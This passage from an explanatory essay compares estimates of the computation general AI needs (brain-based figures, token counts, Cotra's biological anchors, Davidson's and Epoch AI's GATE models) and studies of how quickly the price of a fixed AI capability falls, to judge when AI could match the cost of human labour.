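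Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. The full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, includes two cautions that matter for costs. The experts who agreed to talk to Carlsmith may have leaned towards low figures. The estimates also assume that the computer has enough memory and can move data fast enough, but in practice memory and data transfer often limit AI systems.

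### Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's much higher figure

Earlier forecasters used estimates of 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the computation needed to do a person's work. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders make two corrections to these estimates and argue that they are about 100,000 times too low.

The larger adjustment is for the complexity of a neuron. Earlier estimates treat a synapse as roughly a single number, but a real one contains hundreds of proteins. Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial neural network to predict when one common type of brain cell would fire, and the network needed about 1,000 artificial neurons to do it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders therefore multiply the estimate by 1,000.

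They multiply it by another 100 because a neuron also computes when it stays silent. A neuron fires about once a second but could fire about 100 times, so they count about 100 decisions a second. They write that counting only the spikes is like estimating the size of a computer file by counting the 1s and ignoring the 0s.

The result is 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s. With 10^15 synapses, the lower figure is 100,000 FLOP/s per synapse, compared with about one in the earlier estimates. Carlsmith had considered the same experiment and agreed that it could imply about 10^21 FLOP/s, but found the arguments for lower numbers more convincing.

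Part of the disagreement is about how much of the brain's detail a machine has to copy. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 estimates for simulating a brain: 10^18 FLOP/s for its spiking neurons, 10^22 for the electrical behaviour of its cells, and 10^25 if their chemistry is included. But an AI only has to do the brain's work, which may take much less computation than simulating its cells.

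### What the estimates cost in dollars

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders convert these figures into hourly costs using NVIDIA's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023. They assume it does about 10^15 useful FLOP/s and rents for $2.50 an hour at large scale, roughly half the lowest price they could find at the time. A dollar therefore buys 4×10^14 FLOP/s for an hour.

| Estimate | Computation needed | Cost per hour at the 2023 price |
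|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end | 10^13 FLOP/s | 2.5 cents |
| Moravec | 10^14 instructions per second | About 25 cents |
| Carlsmith, central | 10^15 FLOP/s | $2.50 |
| Carlsmith, high end | 10^17 FLOP/s | $250 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, low end | 10^20 FLOP/s | $250,000 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, high end | 10^21 FLOP/s | $2.5 million |

At this price, an hour of computing at 10^16 FLOP/s costs $25, a little over half the average hourly cost of private-sector labour in the US, $46.89. If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, computing has been cheaper than labour since 2023 at the latest. If Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are right about the brain, and AI needs as much computation as the brain does, computing has to become at least 10,000 times cheaper to match the cost of labour.

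If a machine needs 10^21 FLOP/s to do a person's work, cheaper chips alone could not bring its cost down to a human wage. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that electricity for an H100, including cooling, costs about ten cents an hour. The machine would need a million H100s, so its electricity would cost $100,000 an hour even if the chips were free.

### The cost grid

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders consider ten levels of computation that general AI might need, from 10^16 FLOP/s or less to 10^25 or more, and give each a 10% chance. The range is wide because AI could need more or less computation than a brain. Early designs might need more, since engineers have struggled to equal evolved systems such as muscles and photosynthesis. But AI might also need much less, because it could leave out functions that a job doesn't use, whereas a call-centre worker's brain keeps running its visual areas and athletic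 reflexes during a phone call.

They combine these with five possible improvements in the computation a dollar buys by 2043. Each cell of the grid gives a cost in dollars per hour, which is the computation needed divided by the computation a dollar buys for an hour. The table below shows the six lowest levels of need, with costs recalculated from their price. The last row gives their probability for each improvement.

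| Computation needed | 2023 price | 10 times cheaper | 100 times cheaper | 1,000 times cheaper | 10,000 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP/s or less | $25 | $2.50 | $0.25 | $0.025 | $0.0025 |
| 10^17 | $250 | $25 | $2.50 | $0.25 | $0.025 |
| 10^18 | $2,500 | $250 | $25 | $2.50 | $0.25 |
| 10^19 | $25,000 | $2,500 | $250 | $25 | $2.50 |
| 10^20 | $250,000 | $25,000 | $2,500 | $250 | $25 |
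| 10^21 | $2.5 million | $250,000 | $25,000 | $2,500 | $250 |
| *Probability* | *2%* | *50%* | *40%* | *6%* | *2%* |

Cost is the same along each diagonal, because needing ten times as much computation cancels out a price ten times lower. The $25 diagonal marks the cost of human labour. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders count only the cells below it as success, because their limit of $25 an hour also has to cover training and a robot body, which leaves about $8 an hour for running the AI.

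The probability of each cell is the probability of its row times that of its column. The top row has a probability of 10%, and running costs are low enough in every column except the first. Those columns have a combined probability of 98%, so the row contributes 9.8%. The next three rows add 4.8%, 0.8% and 0.2%, for a total of about 16%. This is their estimate of the chance that running costs will be low enough by 2043.

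This number is sensitive to the threshold for success. It rises from 16% to about 26% if the $25 diagonal counts as success, which would be reasonable for office work at American labour costs.

The assumed need for computation matters much more. Spreading the probability evenly over the five powers of ten in Carlsmith's range, 10^13 to 10^17, would give about 89% with the same prices and the same strict limit. The grid's result is pessimistic mainly because half of the probability lies at 10^21 FLOP/s or above, a level that Carlsmith thinks is very unlikely to be necessary.

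### Christiano's objection

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had advised Open Philanthropy, argued that the high figure doesn't fit what AI can already do. That figure implies that a computer needs a million or more FLOPs to match one spike arriving at one synapse. By 2023 computers equalled people on a range of measurable visual tasks, but if the figure were right, matching human vision should have taken millions of times more computation than anyone had ever used. Robot control programs with a few hundred thousand artificial neurons should also have been much worse at controlling movement than a nematode worm, but they already seemed about as competent as insects.

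Carlsmith's figures for vision show roughly how large the mismatch is. An efficient program classifies a picture with about 10^9 FLOP, so classifying ten pictures a second, about the human rate, takes 10^10 FLOP/s. The visual cortex has 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons. If a brain does the equivalent of 10^20 FLOP/s and only a hundredth of the visual cortex's capacity goes into recognising pictures, that part still does the equivalent of 10^16 to 10^17 FLOP/s, at least a million times what the program uses. The program recognises fewer categories than people do and makes more mistakes on odd images. Carlsmith's most generous allowance for these shortcomings is a factor of 1,000, which leaves a gap of at least a thousandfold.

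Christiano also raised an objection based on the brain's energy use. Even at the physical minimum for erasing bits, 10^20 FLOP/s at ordinary precision would take about 5 watts, a quarter of what the brain runs on, so a brain doing that much computation would have to be surprisingly close to the limit. Sanders replied that neither he nor Allyn-Feuer believes that it is. They can answer the objection with Carlsmith's point that the brain need not work in FLOPs.

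Their main reply is that they never claimed AI must simulate neurons. AI may differ from brains as aeroplanes differ from birds, and they agree that it already beats people at some tasks. They start from the brain because they know of no better starting point, and the grid allows for AI that needs 100,000 times less computation. Sanders added that although an artificial neuron may be a poor substitute for a real one, it would also take many real synapses to reproduce an artificial neuron. He was willing to lower the estimate of the computation needed somewhat. Each tenfold reduction adds about ten percentage points to the 16%.

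The reply answers the charge that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders confuse doing a brain's work with copying it, but it also weakens the case for their grid. If the computation needed to imitate a neuron does not predict how much AI needs for vision, it is hard to see why it should set the middle of the range for accounting or nursing. They could answer that vision is unusually easy, but they would then need another reason to centre the range so high.

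### Counting tokens instead

Another approach compares an AI's output with a person's, without reference to the brain. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words that average about three quarters of a word. Producing a token takes about two FLOP for each of the internal numbers the model uses to produce it. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimate that GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token.

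One way to measure a person's work in tokens is to count the words they think. People think at about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Counting only what they write or say would miss most of their thinking. The other way is to count the tokens an AI model uses to do the same work. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 typically uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, which comes to 800,000 to 8 million for a day's work.

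Both measures imply far less computation than the estimates based on the brain. GPT-5 would need between 8×10^11 and 5×10^12 FLOP/s to match a person's thinking speed, and between 3×10^12 and 2×10^14 FLOP/s to keep up with a person on the software tasks. Even the highest of these rates is a fifth of Carlsmith's central figure, and running at that rate costs less than 50 cents an hour at the 2023 price.

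Denain and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could produce about 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025. They divide this by the number of tokens in a day of human thinking to get 80 million digital workers, or by the number in a day of METR's tasks to get 2.4 to 24 million. Their combined estimate is 7 million, with a 90% chance that the true number is between 400,000 and 300 million.

For comparison, they also estimate the number of workers from the computation a brain needs. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, the same computing capacity, about 10^25 FLOP a day, could run only about 100,000 workers. They describe the difference as a factor of about 500, but the token estimate of 7 million is only 70 times 100,000. A factor of 500 would fit a token estimate of 50 million, which is closer to the "tens of millions" in the article's abstract. The two methods also assume different working days,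 24 hours for the brain calculation and eight for the token calculation. If both used eight hours, the brain calculation would give about 350,000 workers on OpenAI's computers, a twentieth of the token estimate.

The larger weakness is that these "workers" can do only the tasks that GPT-5 can do. Epoch AI stresses that OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees. The amount of work done per token also varies by task. GPT-5 uses far fewer tokens to translate a text than the thinking-speed measure implies a person would need, but many more to fix a program. METR's tasks all involve software, so they may not represent other jobs.

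Counting FLOPs also understates the cost of running these models. Long tasks require a model to keep a lot of text in memory, and chips are then idle much of the time until data arrives. Denain and colleagues assume that OpenAI's chips do only 5% to 30% of the computation they could. At OpenAI's price of $10 per million tokens, an hour-long task cost $1 to $10, many times the cost of the raw computation.

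Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents running at once on leading models, or billions on efficient open models. The choice of model changes the estimate by more than a factor of ten, which is a reason to distrust any single figure for the computation an hour of work requires.

### Whether the brain is a useful yardstick

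Today's models show that useful professional work does not require 10^20 FLOP/s. They are weaker evidence that 10^15 is enough for all work, because the first tasks AI mastered were probably those that need less computation. Arithmetic is an extreme case. Moravec put a person's calculating ability at less than one instruction per second, so a computer can match it with almost no computation, but that is no guide to how much computation a robot cook would need.

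The work AI still can't do might need much more computation. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. If closing the gap takes larger models or longer reasoning, the computation per hour of work will rise. At GPT-5's price of $1 to $10 for an hour-long task, the computation could grow by a factor of 2.5 to 25 before it cost $25, even if prices fell no further.

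The brain is most useful as evidence that general AI need not be impossibly expensive to run. It is much less useful for predicting when AI will cost no more than human labour, because Carlsmith's range alone runs from 2.5 cents to $250 an hour. If running costs fall tenfold every two years, the rate in the essay on the laboratory and the field, that range amounts to eight years of progress.

A machine that needed 10^15 FLOP/s, which is near the middle of the range, would have been cheaper to run in 2023 than an American worker was to employ, if anyone had known how to build it. If that estimate is right, running costs would not delay parity, so the parity date would be close to the capability date. Forecasters would then need to estimate how much computation it takes to train such a machine.

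## Forecasts based on the computation needed to train general AI

Early forecasters asked when a computer as powerful as the brain would become affordable. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used this approach in about 2000 to predict general AI in the late 2020s, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, instead estimated how much computation it would take to train a machine that matches the brain. Tom Davidson's 2023 model and Epoch AI's 2025 model, GATE, both build on her estimate.

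### How the method produces a date

The forecaster first estimates the requirement, which is the total FLOP needed to train general AI. The next step is to project the largest training run anyone could afford in each future year. That depends on how much companies will spend, how many FLOP a dollar buys, and how efficiently algorithms use them. Multiplying the three gives effective compute, in which a twofold gain in algorithmic efficiency counts as twice the computation. The forecast date is the year in which the largest affordable run reaches the requirement:

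**years to wait = log(requirement / largest run today) / log(yearly growth factor of effective compute)**

If the requirement is a million times today's largest run and effective compute grows tenfold a year, the wait is six years.

Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that the method treats computation as a key bottleneck so that forecasters can work with a measurable quantity. The method forecasts when training general AI will become affordable, which is not necessarily when general AI will cost no more than human labour.

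### Cotra's biological anchors

Nobody knows how much computation is needed to train general AI, so Cotra used six guesses based on biology, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight. She reserved 10% of the probability for the possibility that all six were far too low.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | Computation a brain performs while growing up, about 10^24 FLOP | 5% |
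| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, with training examples of up to 17 minutes | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same, with examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, with examples of 12 days to 32 years | 15% |
| Genome | Network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | Computation performed by all nervous systems over evolutionary history | 10% |
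| None of these | Requirement well above the anchors | 10% |

The horizon is how long the machine must act before it receives feedback on its performance. Suppose a network uses 10^16 FLOP for each second of experience and needs 10^13 examples, each lasting one horizon. Training then takes about 3×10^30 FLOP if the horizon is 32 seconds, about 3×10^33 if it is nine hours, and about 3×10^36 if it is a year.

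Cotra put the evolution anchor at about 10^41 FLOP, 17 orders of magnitude above the lifetime anchor. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, puts the evolution anchor at 10^45 FLOP. But the very high and very low anchors roughly cancel out. According to the retrospective, the forecast barely changes if one keeps only the anchor its author finds most plausible, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days.

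Cotra's report gave a 15% chance of "transformative" AI by 2036 and a 50% chance by about 2050. In 2022 she moved her own median to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030. Part of the change corrected an error. In 2020 a dollar bought nearly ten times more computation than she had assumed, and at the growth rate in her model, correcting this makes the forecast about two years earlier.

She considered the change in what she was forecasting the most important. In 2020 she had pictured AI that could do almost everything a remote worker can do. By 2022 she thought it would be enough for AI to automate most AI research, because such a system would soon help to produce the remaining capabilities. Her two medians therefore refer to different events, and the later forecast depends more on AI speeding up its own development.

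Cotra now works at METR, and she now forecasts much faster progress than she used to. In January 2026, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 10% chance of near-full automation of AI research by the end of the year, and a 5% chance of AI that outperforms top human experts. About a month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she called her January forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

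Her most recent published view, from 6 November 2026, is in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). She argues that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the speed-up METR had just reported at Anthropic compounds. This is a conditional extrapolation rather than a median forecast, and the evidence is mixed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a similar measure.

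### Why the 2020 forecast was too slow

Astral Codex Ten attributes most of Cotra's error to her estimate of algorithmic progress. She and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Their projections of spending and chip prices were close to what happened. However, they expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, and algorithms actually became about three times as efficient each year. Over ten years, the expected rate multiplies effective compute by 14 and the actual rate by 59,000.

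Cotra had relied mainly on a study of AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. By 2019, researchers could match its performance with 44 times less computation, so the computation needed had halved about every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers cannot directly optimise a system that nobody has built. Later research found that measured efficiency gains are much larger on hard tasks than on easy ones, and AlexNet's task had become easy. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

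Two critics had identified the weakness. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's elaborate model depended on one or two rough guesses. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that the forecast was overconfident because the model used single values instead of ranges for quantities such as algorithmic progress. Cotra's report gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the retrospective's median forecast.

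### Davidson's model and Crox's update

Davidson kept a brain-based requirement, 10^36 FLOP with the algorithms of 2022, and also modelled the period before AI training reaches it. In his central estimate, AI that can do 20% of tasks needs a ten-thousandth of that computation, and AI that can do 1% needs a millionth. These weaker systems affect the forecast because they help with research and attract money. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a "wake-up" in the model, when investors recognise what AI could earn and spending starts to rise much faster. The model gave a date in the early 2040s.

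In *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), John Crox reran the model with newer data. Crox raised the assumed growth in effective compute from about 2.5-fold a year to about twelvefold, based on Epoch AI's estimate, and cut the training requirement to 2×10^32 FLOP.

| Version of Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original | 2040 |
| Faster growth only | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
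| Both changes | Late 2028 |
| Both, averaged over scenarios that mostly assume slowing growth | 2030 |

The lower requirement is based on existing AI systems rather than the brain. Crox estimated that leading AI systems of late 2024 had used about 10^27 effective FLOP and could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. On Davidson's scale, going from 2.5% to 100% takes a little over five more orders of magnitude, which gives 2×10^32 effective FLOP.

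This has the advantage of starting from systems that exist. But Crox admits that the 2.5% is hard to support with evidence. The figure also describes AI research, whereas the model's date is for the whole economy, including manual work. Crox argues that full automation of research would multiply effective compute by more than a million within a year, enough to produce AI that could do everything else. Even then, companies might need more time to build the robots.

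The forecast date also depends on the assumed gap between partial and full automation. With a starting share of 1% and a gap of eight orders of magnitude instead of six, the requirement rises to 10^35 and the date moves to about 2035. In Crox's scenario, which assumed a starting share of 10%, a gap of 4.5 orders of magnitude and no slowdown in growth, AI would automate all tasks by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's November tests on its own staff's work showed that this was clearly too early.

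Other forecasters have also moved away from basing their estimates on the brain. The model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses METR's measured time horizons to set the effective compute needed for an "automated coder". This is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Measured performance is a better guide than an analogy with biology, but these measurements cover only software work.

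### GATE and the sensitivity of dates

*GATE* (Epoch AI, 2025) connects the same kind of estimate to a model of the world economy. Its default requirement for AI that can do every task is 10^36.5 effective FLOP, with a range of 10^33 to 10^41. Epoch AI took both the default and the range from Cotra, so the three models' similar requirements are not independent evidence.

*GATE* assumes that AI could already automate 10% of the economy's tasks at the start of 2025. Epoch AI inferred this partly from global spending on computing and partly from a study of how automation changed work between 1987 and 2017. With the default settings, the share of tasks AI can automate starts to rise when effective training compute reaches about 4×10^30 FLOP. Each tenfold increase then adds about 15 percentage points, until AI can automate every task at 10^36.5 FLOP.

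The faster effective compute grows, the less a higher training requirement delays the forecast date. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, a tenfold higher requirement delays the date by about eleven months (1/log₁₀ 12 = 0.93 years). If it grows threefold a year, the delay is 2.1 years. The table below applies both rates to *GATE*'s starting point, in which the largest training run at the start of 2025 uses 5×10^25 FLOP. It leaves out any speed-up from AI doing research.

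| Requirement in effective FLOP | Twelvefold growth | Twelvefold until 2030, then threefold | Threefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 2032 | 2034 | 2040 |
| 10^36.5 | 2035 | 2041 | 2048 |
| 10^41 | 2039 | 2051 | 2057 |

An uncertainty of eight orders of magnitude in the computation required amounts to seven years at twelvefold annual growth and 17 years at threefold growth. The growth rate matters at least as much, since it moves the date for the default requirement by 13 years.

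The middle column is the most realistic if the recent boom cannot last. Crox thinks physical computation can keep growing at its current pace only until about 2030, after which the next generation of data centres would cost close to $1 trillion. In that column, the default requirement gives 2041, about 14 years from now, which is close to several of the survey medians. A forecaster who expects AI research to accelerate would give an earlier date.

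### Where the models count running costs

The models differ widely in how they treat the cost of running the trained system.

| Model | What must be true on the date | Treatment of running costs |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Somebody can afford to train the system | Not part of the date |
| Davidson | Organisations could profitably automate every task within a year | Part of the definition of automation |
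| Crox's scenarios | The largest training run reaches the requirement | Assumed to be competitive, not calculated year by year |
| GATE | AI can do every task, though possibly at great expense | Calculated for each task |

Davidson's date is the closest to a parity date, because a task counts as automatable only if using AI for it would be profitable. Cotra's is a capability date. She concentrates on training because a company that could afford to train the AI could also run an enormous number of copies. A training run of 10^34 FLOP uses as much computation as running 30 billion machines at 10^16 FLOP/s each for a year.

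*GATE* treats full automation as a question of what AI can do, then calculates how many "digital workers" the available computation can support. It assumes that a single planner divides the world's computation between training and running AI, and uses AI for a task only if the benefit exceeds the cost. One digital worker replaces one human worker on a task, and the model leaves out the cost of failed attempts and of checking.

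### Trading training for running costs

A company can get harder work out of a model without training a larger one, by letting the model reason for longer or try many answers and keep the best. *GATE* represents this with a simple rule:

**effective capability = training compute × (running multiplier)^(1/2)**

The running multiplier is how many times more computation a model uses on a task than it would if it had enough training. The reduction in training it can make up for is the square root of the multiplier, so a company must use 100 times more computation to run a model with ten times less training. *GATE* caps the multiplier at 10^5, so extra running can make up for at most about 316 times less training. An AI trained with 10^34 effective FLOP could then do every task that would normally require 10^36.5. A model trained with less than 10^34 could not do the hardest of these tasks, however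 much computation was used to run it.

The trade-off brings the capability date forward by 2.3 years at twelvefold growth and by 5.2 years at threefold growth. But the first general AI would then be very expensive to run. In *GATE*, a digital worker on the hardest tasks needs 10^24 FLOP a year with enough training, and 10^29 with the smallest training run that works. Epoch AI reached the lower figure by multiplying Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain by 10 to 100.

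The table below shows the resulting costs if a company trains the model on $1 trillion worth of chips for a year and then runs it on the same chips.

| Training run in effective FLOP | Computation per digital worker per year | Digital workers the chips can run | Chips per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^36.5 | 10^24 FLOP | 3 trillion | 32 cents |
| 10^35.5 | 10^26 FLOP | 3 billion | $316 |
| 10^34.5 | 10^28 FLOP | 3 million | $316,000 |
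| 10^34 | 10^29 FLOP | 100,000 | $10 million |

*GATE* assumes that chips depreciate by 30% a year. In the bottom row, the chips for each digital worker therefore lose $3 million in value a year, about 30 times what a full-time American private-sector employee costs (roughly $97,500, at $46.89 an hour). In the row above, they lose about $95,000, slightly less than the employee costs, but this excludes the digital worker's electricity and other expenses.

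In this example, AI reaches approximate cost parity on the hardest tasks once effective training compute is about three times the minimum for general AI. That takes six months at twelvefold annual growth and a year at threefold annual growth. The delay is short because running costs fall both as each unit of effective compute gets cheaper and as better-trained models need fewer units.

Running costs matter more if general AI is easier to train. With Crox's requirement of 2×10^32 FLOP, the same trade-off, and $10 billion of chips, the smallest sufficient training run would leave enough computing power for only about six digital workers on the hardest tasks. Cost parity with human labour would follow after about 14 months at twelvefold growth, or two and a half years at threefold growth. A lower training requirement brings forward both general AI and cost parity, but widens the gap between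 them.

With these numbers, training is therefore the main constraint, and leaving out the cost of computation at run time makes the forecast too early by only months or a few years. This result depends on three assumptions that nobody has tested on general AI: that the hardest work needs little more computation than a brain uses, that the square-root rule still holds at this scale, and that the AI's work needs no costly checking. The trade-off itself is real, and Astral Codex Ten notes that time horizons began growing faster around 2024, when companies began to have models reason for longer before answering. Cotra's model did not measure that kind of progress.

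### Whether enough computation is enough

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected this approach entirely. According to Astral Codex Ten, he distrusted the anchors and expected general AI to need a new kind of method, which no efficiency multiplier could represent. Similarly, engineers could build an aeroplane in 1920 but not in 1900, and having more of the materials available in 1900 would not have changed that.

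The lifetime anchor gives this objection some support. A brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in its first 30 years. The largest training runs of 2025 probably used more than a hundred times as much and did not produce general AI. They evidently lacked some of the methods or experience that people learn with. Cotra gave this anchor a weight of only 5%, so its failure changes her forecast little. But a defender of the method can always point to a larger anchor that no training run has reached yet, which makes the method hard to refute.

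Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* accepts most of the specific criticisms of the anchors but defends them as rough limits that were never meant to give an exact year. If evolution produced human intelligence with a certain amount of computation, the date when companies can afford that amount is a plausible latest date for general AI. However, evolution also had a world full of organisms to act on, and a company would need some substitute for that as well as the computation.

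Progress since 2020 is stronger evidence against Yudkowsky's objection. AI has improved roughly as predicted when companies increased effective compute, and Astral Codex Ten finds no change since then large enough to count as the new method he had in mind. His objection also suggests that general AI would arrive before Cotra's median, because he argued that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first.

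Training also needs things that a count of FLOP leaves out. *GATE* acknowledges that it ignores the supply and quality of data. Crox expects energy to become a serious obstacle for training runs of about 10^29 physical FLOP, chip production and data at about 10^30, and communication within data centres at about 10^31. Better algorithms would have to make up any remaining shortfall in computation, and *GATE* by default limits their total gain from 2025 onwards to a factor of 10,000.

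A run of 10^30 physical FLOP with that full gain would count as 10^34 effective FLOP, the minimum needed to train AI that can do every task under the default requirement. If those limits held, AI could do the hardest work only with the full 10^5 multiplier on its running costs. Larger training runs could no longer reduce those costs, so matching the cost of human labour would depend on cheaper hardware.

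## How fast the price of a given AI ability falls

Once one AI model can do a piece of work, other models can usually do it for much less money within a year or two. The fixed-capability price is the lowest available price for a given level of performance, typically a given score on a test. If general AI costs more than human labour when it first appears, the gap between the capability date and the parity date depends on how fast this price falls.

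### Where the savings come from

The price of an answer from a language model is roughly the product of four quantities:

**price of an answer = tokens per answer × FLOP per token × cost per FLOP × markup**

The markup is the seller's price divided by the seller's computing cost. The price of an answer is the product of the four quantities, so halving all of them divides the price by 16.

Better hardware lowers the cost per FLOP. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that computation per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year over six decades. Estimates for AI chips are lower. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculated that NVIDIA's H100 did about 2.1 times as much computation per dollar as the A100 of three years earlier, a gain of roughly 27% a year.

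Counting FLOP may understate the improvement. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the capacity of AI chips to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing capacity had grown only 2.6-fold.

Better algorithms mostly lower the FLOP per token. One method, mixture of experts, divides a model into parts and uses only a few of them for each token. Another, distillation, trains a small model on the output of a larger one. In Epoch AI's price data, GPT-3, which has 175 billion internal numbers, cost $60 per million tokens in November 2021 and scored 44% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. In September 2024 a Llama model from Meta with about 3 billion internal numbers, trained partly on the output of larger Llama models, cost 8 cents and scored 64%. The price per token fell 750-fold. The smaller size can account for a factor of nearly 60, and better chips,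 more efficient use of them and lower markups must account for the remaining factor of 13.

Shorter reasoning makes each answer cheaper. Many recent models write out pages of intermediate steps before they answer, and the buyer pays for every token. At the same price per token, a model that needs a tenth as many tokens costs a tenth as much per answer. None of the price studies below separates this saving from the others.

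Competition lowers the markup. In August 2026 PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all cut or frozen their prices within six weeks.

### What the price studies found

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, collected the lowest token prices on offer between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied these by the number of tokens each model used on three tests: GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions), a set of competition mathematics problems, and SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software). For each test they then fitted this equation:

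**log(price of running the test) = a + b × score + c × time**

The score is on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The number c gives the yearly change in price for a fixed score. The main analysis includes only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. The price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on the science test, 11.7-fold in mathematics and 4.7-fold in software, which the paper summarises as five to ten times a year. The software figure rests on 13 data points, and its 90% interval runs from a price rise to a 32-fold fall.

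To isolate the effect of algorithms, they looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies sell access to the same open model, so markups should be small. Dividing the fall in open-model prices by the fall in hardware costs gives a factor of about three a year. In the table below, the last column is the fall for all models divided by the fall for open ones.

| Test | Total yearly fall | Hardware | Algorithms | Competition and other causes |
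|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 5.3-fold | 1.4-fold | 3.2-fold | 1.2-fold |
| Mathematics | 11.7-fold | 1.4-fold | 3.3-fold | 2.5-fold |

The algorithms column is a remainder, so it includes distillation, better training data and any change in the length of reasoning. It is also imprecise, with 90% intervals from about 1.5 to 7 for science and 1.4 to 8 for mathematics. The hardware adjustment may be slightly too large. Gundlach and colleagues assume that costs fall 30% a year, but the source they cite is titled "Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year", and an improvement of that size would cut costs by only 23%. Using 23% raises the algorithmic gain to about 3.5-fold.

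The choice of models matters more. Across all open models, including poor-value ones, the price of a given science score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than the improvement in hardware. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers of the other models were aiming for speed or for abilities the test does not measure. The threefold gain therefore applies to a buyer who keeps switching to the best-value model.

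Epoch AI's 2025 study found much faster falls. It tracked the price per token of the cheapest model that could match the scores of well-known models on six tests. The price of matching GPT-4's score on the science questions fell 40-fold a year. For other scores, the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. The steepest trend comes from four models released within seven months of 2024, during which the price of matching GPT-4o's science score dropped from $7.50 to 12 cents per million tokens. Seven months is a short period for calculating a yearly rate, and Epoch AI doubted that the fastest falls would persist.

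*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), published by Epoch AI in September 2026, tracks the lowest price per answer at which models reached given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The price fell by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The fall was 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold in games. In one case that was far from typical, the price of a 75% score on the science test fell about 725-fold in less than 18 months, or more than 80-fold a year. It went from 30 cents a question with a model from OpenAI's o3 series in January 2025 to 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna.

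Much of the disagreement between studies comes from how recently AI reached the abilities they track. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, slowing to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Gundlach and colleagues find a 31-fold yearly fall for the highest band of science scores and a 1.7-fold fall for the lowest. A study that includes many recent milestones will therefore report a faster decline. Epoch AI's slowest trends, at about ninefold a year, were for matching GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early and fairly weak model.

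Measuring the price per token instead of per answer also makes the fall look faster when newer models use more tokens per answer. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason why their estimate is lower than Epoch AI's. Their data also starts in April 2024, after some of the largest early price cuts, and includes almost ten times as many models per test.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower fall by tracking the whole market instead of its cheapest models. It combines 21,024 list prices with a measure of each model's ability based on 64 tests. For a given ability, the price per token fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (95% interval 10% to 59%), but it did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

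This index gives models that few people buy the same weight as popular ones. For 56 models with usage data in 2025, Zhu finds that prices fell sevenfold a year, or 21-fold when the most-used models count for more. Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, but the data were too weak to show whether that price had risen or fallen. Zhu had to apply token counts from the summer of 2026 to every earlier month.

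By contrast, CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, which does use the price of a task, estimates that a given level of ability cost about a thirtieth as much in August 2026 as a year earlier. This could be consistent with the flat prices Zhu reports for 2026 if newer models need fewer tokens for a task, or if the cheapest models improved more than the rest.

| Source | Period | What it prices | Yearly fall |
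|---|---|---|---|
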